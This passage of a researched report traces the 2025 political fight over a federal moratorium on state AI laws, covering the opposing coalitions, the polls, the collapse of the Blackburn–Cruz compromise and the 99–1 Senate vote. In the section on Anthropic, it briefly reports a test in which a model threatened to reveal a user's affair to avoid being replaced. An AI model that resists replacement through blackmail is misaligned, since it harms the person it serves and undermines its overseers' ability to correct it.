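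Arnold and Bullock considered the two parts together and concluded that the act as a whole would probably lose its protection. The child-safety groups were more confident and wrote that the act was "certain to have a disproportionate impact on AI". Haykel had been more cautious three weeks earlier, when assessing the versions before the compromise. Haykel wrote that the result would depend on whether a court looked only at the 2024 act or at Tennessee's whole publicity law, in which the act could be seen as closing a loophole.

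Cruz and Blackburn, who wrote the compromise, maintained that the ELVIS Act was safe. Cruz had said even before the compromise that the moratorium "does not impact in any way" the act, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Blackburn said that the new text exempted state laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued that the text only clarified an existing exemption. He accused opponents of trying to scare people, and expected states to stretch the exemption to cover laws that were really about AI. But he did not explain what the words "undue or disproportionate burden" would do if they did not limit the exemption.

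The opponents' best-supported claim was that the condition would lead to lawsuits. The law firm Goodwin, which was not part of the coalition, also found that the condition created "new legal uncertainty", in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). A musician suing under the ELVIS Act might have waited years for courts to decide what the condition meant. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, pointed out that common law was subject to the condition on either reading, so even an ordinary negligence claim could have failed if it burdened AI too much. In this respect the compromise was arguably worse for the public than the text it replaced.

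These problems would have arisen only in states that accepted some of the $500 million. The child-safety groups predicted that many states with AI laws would refuse the money, leaving the patchwork in place. This prediction was a good argument against the compromise, but it undercut their warning that the compromise threatened safeguards "in all fifty states".

### AI-safety groups and Anthropic

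AI-safety organizations work mainly on the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Several campaigned hard against the moratorium. Encode, founded by young activists, had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, signed the child-safety letter of 30 June.

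The joint letters barely mentioned catastrophic risk. The Demand Progress coalition gave it half a sentence, about cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. The Leadership Conference letter and the child-safety letters of 27 and 30 June did not mention it. Even Encode wrote about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly in a statement quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. ARI's report gave one sentence to SB 1047 and New York's similar RAISE Act.

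One reason was that no state had yet enacted a law on catastrophic risk. Haykel assessed only enacted laws, so none of the sixteen covered it. California and New York passed such laws later in 2025, and the moratorium would have made each unenforceable if it had bound that state. AI-safety groups may also have judged that harm to children would persuade more senators. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI-policy newsletter Transformer, called the outcome a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. It speculated that a moratorium limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

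ARI was also less hostile to preemption than its allies were. Haykel wrote that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies the cost of following many different laws. Haykel objected that Congress had offered nothing to replace the state laws.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was the most prominent opponent to write about the dangers of advanced AI. He published an article against the moratorium in the New York Times on 5 June. He believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. As an example of the risks, he described a test in which one of Anthropic's own models had access to a user's emails and learned that the user planned to replace it. The model threatened to reveal the user's affair unless he changed his mind.

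Amodei wanted Congress to require AI developers to publish how they test their models and what they do to reduce the risks. Until it did, states could pass similar laws. He accepted that federal law could later override them, provided it set a national standard. His proposal would have required little change from Anthropic, which already published this information voluntarily. But the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against the moratorium, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

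In June 2026, Amodei went further, writing that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### The Heritage Foundation

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank close to many Republicans in Congress, also objected to the moratorium. *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane, 2025) argued that the moratorium's definition of automated decision systems could cover TikTok's main feed and Instagram's recommendations. At least twelve states had laws requiring parental consent or age checks for minors on social media, and Cochrane thought companies could use the moratorium against those laws. Haykel rated three state laws on children's use of social media as "possibly" at risk for the same reason, but noted that they did not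 seem to be the intended target.

Cochrane supported some preemption. He wanted Congress to block "high-risk bills" modeled on those of California and Colorado, which he said would impose "doomer AI standards" on the rest of the country. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't fit Colorado's law well because that law is about discrimination. Heritage was thus willing to give up the state laws that civil-rights and AI-safety groups most wanted. This lends some support to Transformer's guess that a narrower moratorium could have passed.

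### Polls on the moratorium

Two of the organizations commissioned polls. Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media in May 2025 and found that 59 percent opposed adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31 percent. Some of the other questions were leading. Common Sense Media reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) that 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

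The Institute for Family Studies asked a plainer question in a YouGov poll on 18 June. The poll asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports that 55 percent were opposed, 18 percent were in favor and 27 percent were unsure. Trump voters were opposed by a margin of more than 20 points. The question included neither side's arguments, and it did not mention that under the Senate version a state could keep its laws by giving up federal money.

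A poll for the other side shows how much the wording mattered. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, had Morning Consult survey 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June. *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 69 percent agreed that a patchwork of state laws on AI development would entrench big developers and make it harder for small ones to compete. Many voters evidently agreed with whichever argument they heard. The YouGov result is the best evidence of the three and suggests that the moratorium was unpopular but that many voters had not formed an opinion. In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies asked about blocking state AI laws through the defense bill and got nearly the same answer, with 57 percent opposed and 19 percent in favor (*Poll*).

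### Response to the Great American AI Act

Most of these organizations kept opposing preemption in 2026. In March, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, replied in *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026) that the federal government could "set the floor" but should not stop states from passing their own AI safety laws.

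The draft Great American AI Act, released in June, was a harder test of the coalition because it would have preempted only state laws on AI development. AI-safety groups had the most to lose, since the laws they want apply to developers. Many of the laws that civil-rights and child-safety groups defended in 2025 regulate how AI is used.

The coalition nevertheless stayed together. ARI and Encode joined Public Citizen, Demand Progress and the youth group Design It For Us in collecting thousands of petitions against the draft from voters in Massachusetts, the home state of its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan. ARI also held a press conference with union leaders and civil-rights and child-safety advocates, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. A year earlier ARI had accepted that preemption could be useful in principle, but it campaigned against this draft even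 though the preemption was much narrower and was part of a federal AI bill.

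## Hawley, Greene, Bannon and the collapse of the Senate compromise

After the parliamentarian let the moratorium stay in the bill, opponents could remove it only by amendment. Democrats and allied independents held 47 of the Senate's 100 seats. An amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it, so they needed four Republican votes. The loudest Republican opponents were populists, who supported Trump but distrusted large technology companies. Many of them believed these companies had stifled conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

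### Hawley in the Senate

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed the moratorium in May, before the Senate had written its own version. He called it "really terrible policy" and said he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights" (NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*). He argued that people had a right to protect their personal information and artists a right to protect their work, and that the moratorium would prevent states from defending either. He also argued from federalism that states should be able to "try out different regimes" (Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into ‘big, beautiful bill’ could be deleted*). On 12 June he told Whitford and Hughes (2025), in *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue*, that the measure was "extremely broadly written".

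Hawley was right about how broad the moratorium was, but his examples were less well chosen. Most of a state's privacy law would have survived, and copyright in songs and books comes from federal law, which the moratorium did not touch. Artists did stand to lose state protections for their voices and likenesses.

A single senator can do little about a provision that party leaders want, but any senator can force a vote on an amendment during the "vote-a-rama", the long run of votes before the Senate passes a reconciliation bill. By 6 June Hawley was planning to work with Democrats to force such a vote, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), and within days he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were drafting the amendment. He repeated the threat on Steve Bannon's podcast on 24 June. The next day Marsha Blackburn sent the Senate majority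 leader, John Thune, a letter, also signed by Hawley, opposing the moratorium, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Hawley's leverage was limited to the amendment, however, and he voted for the final bill.

### Greene in the House

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill on 22 May. On 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the moratorium, which was on pages 278 and 279. She called it "a violation of state rights" and said she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium included. Several Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill, according to the Washington Examiner (2025). The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so a no vote from Greene would have defeated it.

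Greene also argued that nobody could predict what AI would be able to do in ten years. Speaker Mike Johnson replied that states could still pass criminal laws and generally applicable laws, which was true of the House text, and that Congress would regulate AI itself. Greene told Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that she had not yet seen any such federal bill. She also expected most states to regulate lightly because governors want AI jobs. That is plausible, but it does not address the worry of the moratorium's supporters about the strictest state.

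Ted Cruz told NOTUS that he was not too concerned about Greene's opposition. The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 214, so Greene could not have defeated it alone, though she and one other Republican could have. Nobody knew the margin in June, and some members of the hard-line conservative House Freedom Caucus, to which Greene no longer belonged, had also criticized the moratorium. Greene probably mattered more for the attention she attracted. Nguyen reported in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge, July 2025) that conservative media took up the issue after her post.

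### Bannon, Davis and "AI amnesty"

Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist for Trump, hosts *War Room*, a show that urges its audience to call Republican members of Congress. Mike Davis, a lawyer who knows Trump well enough to text him, runs the Article III Project, a conservative advocacy group. Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press. He told Nguyen that the companies wanted to "steal every copyright in the world", harm children for profit and silence conservatives.

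Bannon said he was not against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI" controlled by a few men. He named Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, although Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium. Some of Bannon's circle also had religious objections. Joe Allen, who works on *War Room*, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that building AI was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake.

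The slogan "AI amnesty" was effective but described the moratorium poorly. An amnesty forgives offenses, whereas the moratorium would have suspended some state laws and left general laws on fraud and discrimination in force. Davis's point about copyright was wrong for the same reason as Hawley's. The slogan was most accurate for duties that existed only in AI laws, such as chatbot disclosure.

### From the compromise to the vote

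Blackburn was the Republican Cruz most needed to win over. She did not object to preemption itself, but in May she had said that until Congress passed "something that is federally preemptive, we can't call for a moratorium". On 18 June she held an online discussion with Maria Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states about how the moratorium could harm consumers.

On Sunday 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced their compromise, which cut the moratorium to five years and added conditional exemptions. According to a Politico report cited by Transformer, Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. Cruz could now lose Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky, another Republican critic, and still have 51 votes. But that evening the Institute for Law & AI argued that the exemptions would probably not protect the laws Blackburn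 cared about.

Much of what is known about the next day comes from Bannon, Davis and lobbyists who spoke to Nguyen. At 8 a.m. on Monday 30 June, Davis called Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had assumed the matter was settled. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original", and the two spent hours on air urging viewers to call their senators. Davis later counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people.

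As soon as Davis went off the air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he promised her his audience's support and told her, "don't think you have to compromise". Meanwhile, advocacy groups were sending the legal analysis to Senate leaders. Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, also filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. By 2 p.m. a technology industry lobbyist had heard that Blackburn would offer one too.

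At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on *War Room* that Blackburn had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide told reporters that she had not, but Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m. in a statement, saying that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (CFO Dive). An hour later she filed the strike amendment with Cantwell as a cosponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then added her name. Cruz told a reporter at around 10 p.m. that "the night is young".

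Cruz's best remaining hope was Trump, who had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend. Cruz said Trump had told him it was "a terrific agreement". Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse it publicly at 1 a.m., but he did not. Davis says he had urged Trump to stay neutral, while Sacks, Cruz and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, pressed Trump to back it.

Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, according to the log of the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). He said the compromise "would have passed easily" and blamed its failure on "outside interests", as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported. His list of opponents included China, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and "radical left-wing groups". He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also objected,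 as Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He then withdrew the compromise. Voting on the amendment to strike the moratorium began at 4:09 a.m., and by 4:24 the Senate had adopted it 99 to 1.

### How many senators opposed the moratorium

The real division was much closer than 99 to 1. The 47 Democrats and independents, with Hawley, Paul and Blackburn, made 50, one vote short. Collins made 51. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, another Republican moderate, would have made 52. The Congressional Record (2025) lists her as becoming a cosponsor on 30 June but does not give the hour. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican whom The Texas Tribune had listed among the most ardent critics, would have made 53 if he had voted in line with what he had been saying.

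By this count, the opponents might have won even without Blackburn's vote, since the Democrats, Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski make 51. But Collins and Murkowski supported an amendment that Blackburn had sponsored. They might not have supported Cantwell and Markey's version if Blackburn, previously the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic, had still been defending the compromise.

The remaining Republicans had not all changed their minds. Cruz, who had written the Senate's moratorium, voted to remove it. Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had both defended the idea in June, did the same. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which had backed the moratorium, said that Republican leaders had wanted a vote of 100 to 0 so that the party could reunite before the vote on the whole bill, and that everyone would understand that the total was not "the real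 count". He called the outcome "a really close win for opponents". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who opposed the moratorium, quoted and accepted this account in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, but added that leaders chose a unanimous vote only after enough Republicans had begun to desert.

Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but his account fits the arithmetic. Nguyen instead thought the 52 Republican votes showed the populists' power. That is hard to reconcile with the response of Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that had produced the moratorium, who said within days that he would look for another way to pass preemption.

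### Why Tillis voted no

The only senator who voted to keep the moratorium was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement after Trump attacked him over the bill. Tillis does not appear to have explained the vote, and the explanations others have offered are weak.

The Senate log shows that at 1:53 a.m. Tillis joined every other Republican in voting to waive the budget rules, which would have let an amendment by John Kennedy of Louisiana on teachers' taxes go forward. This contradicts Mowshowitz's initial claim that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. Brown and O'Brien noted that Tillis opposed the whole budget bill, but so did Collins and Paul, who both voted to remove the moratorium. Chilson said only that Tillis had not been much involved in the dispute. Tillis had no election ahead of him, so he had less reason than his colleagues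 to join a show of unity. This may explain why he felt free to vote no, but it does not show that he supported the moratorium.

### Who caused the defeat

Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the reversal. Some people with little reason to flatter them also credited them. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said that events "basically went down the way" the two men described. Adam Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". Bannon announced Blackburn's decision two hours before she did, so he was clearly in touch with her.

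Contact with Blackburn does not show that she was persuaded, however, and after the article appeared, her spokesperson disputed the claim that Bannon had changed her mind. The figure of 9,000 contacts is Davis's own and averages only 90 per senator. Davis's influence on Trump is also uncertain. Trump may have stayed silent because Davis asked him to, but he also wanted the bill on his desk by 4 July and had little to gain from a fight over one small part of it.

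Transformer gave more weight to the legal analysis and the groups that circulated it. Blackburn had accepted a moratorium when she believed it would spare laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, and she withdrew once she learned that it might not. This fits her remarks on the Senate floor, where she cited "problems with the language", and the timing, since the analysis came out the night before Davis called Bannon. But the two campaigns overlapped. Bannon and Davis told their audience about a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end protections for children and creators, a cruder version of the lawyers' argument.

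Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) traced the defeat further back, to Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to broadband money. Opponents could then warn every state that its whole grant was at risk, which gave rural states a reason to care about a dispute over AI.

State officials can also claim some credit for the compromise's collapse. Blackburn told the Senate she regretted that it would not "protect our governors, our legislators, state legislators, our attorney generals" or worried House members. Tennessee's Republican governor and attorney general had both signed letters against the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had organized the governors' letter, called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors", but she also credited Blackburn with "leading the charge". The letters help explain why Blackburn originally opposed the moratorium and why other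 Republicans could safely join her. They cannot explain why she changed her mind on Monday, because she already knew about them when she made the deal on Sunday.

The legal analysis best explains why Blackburn withdrew, because it was new and concerned the laws she had been trying to save. Bannon and Davis probably made it easier for her to act on it by promising that Trump's supporters would defend her. Trump's silence then left Cruz without a way to win the others back. The evidence does not show that any one of these groups would have succeeded alone.

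Concern about extreme AI risk seems to have had little to do with the result. Mowshowitz, who worries about that risk more than any other, wrote that the decisive opposition had "essentially nothing to do with" it. Transformer reached a similar view because Blackburn was willing to accept a moratorium that exempted only laws unrelated to extreme risk. Mowshowitz slightly overstated this by writing that hardly anyone raised extreme risk aloud. Greene told Caldwell that AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all", and the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, planned to show conservative audiences advertisements about AI "going rogue" that used past warnings from Cruz himself. But Blackburn's stated concern was that technology companies would "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful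 Bill* (2025)).

### Later positions

Hawley, Paul and Bannon opposed the November 2025 attempt to revive the moratorium through the defense bill, according to UnHerd (2025). Hawley had by then moved on to proposing federal rules, introducing a bill with Blumenthal in September that would require developers to put their most advanced AI systems through a federal evaluation before releasing them. Greene also opposed the November attempt, but she broke with Trump that month and left Congress in January 2026.

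Blackburn returned to her May 2025 position that Congress may override state laws if it passes protections of its own. In December 2025 she proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a single federal rulebook for AI with safeguards for children and creators.

In January 2026 Bannon called the dispute over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington", according to The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026). In May he and more than 60 other Trump allies, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, signed a letter asking Trump to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This request for a federal power to keep a model off the market went beyond Bannon's 2025 position that Washington should leave the states alone. Later that week Trump backed out of signing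 an executive order on AI after technology billionaires lobbied him, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).
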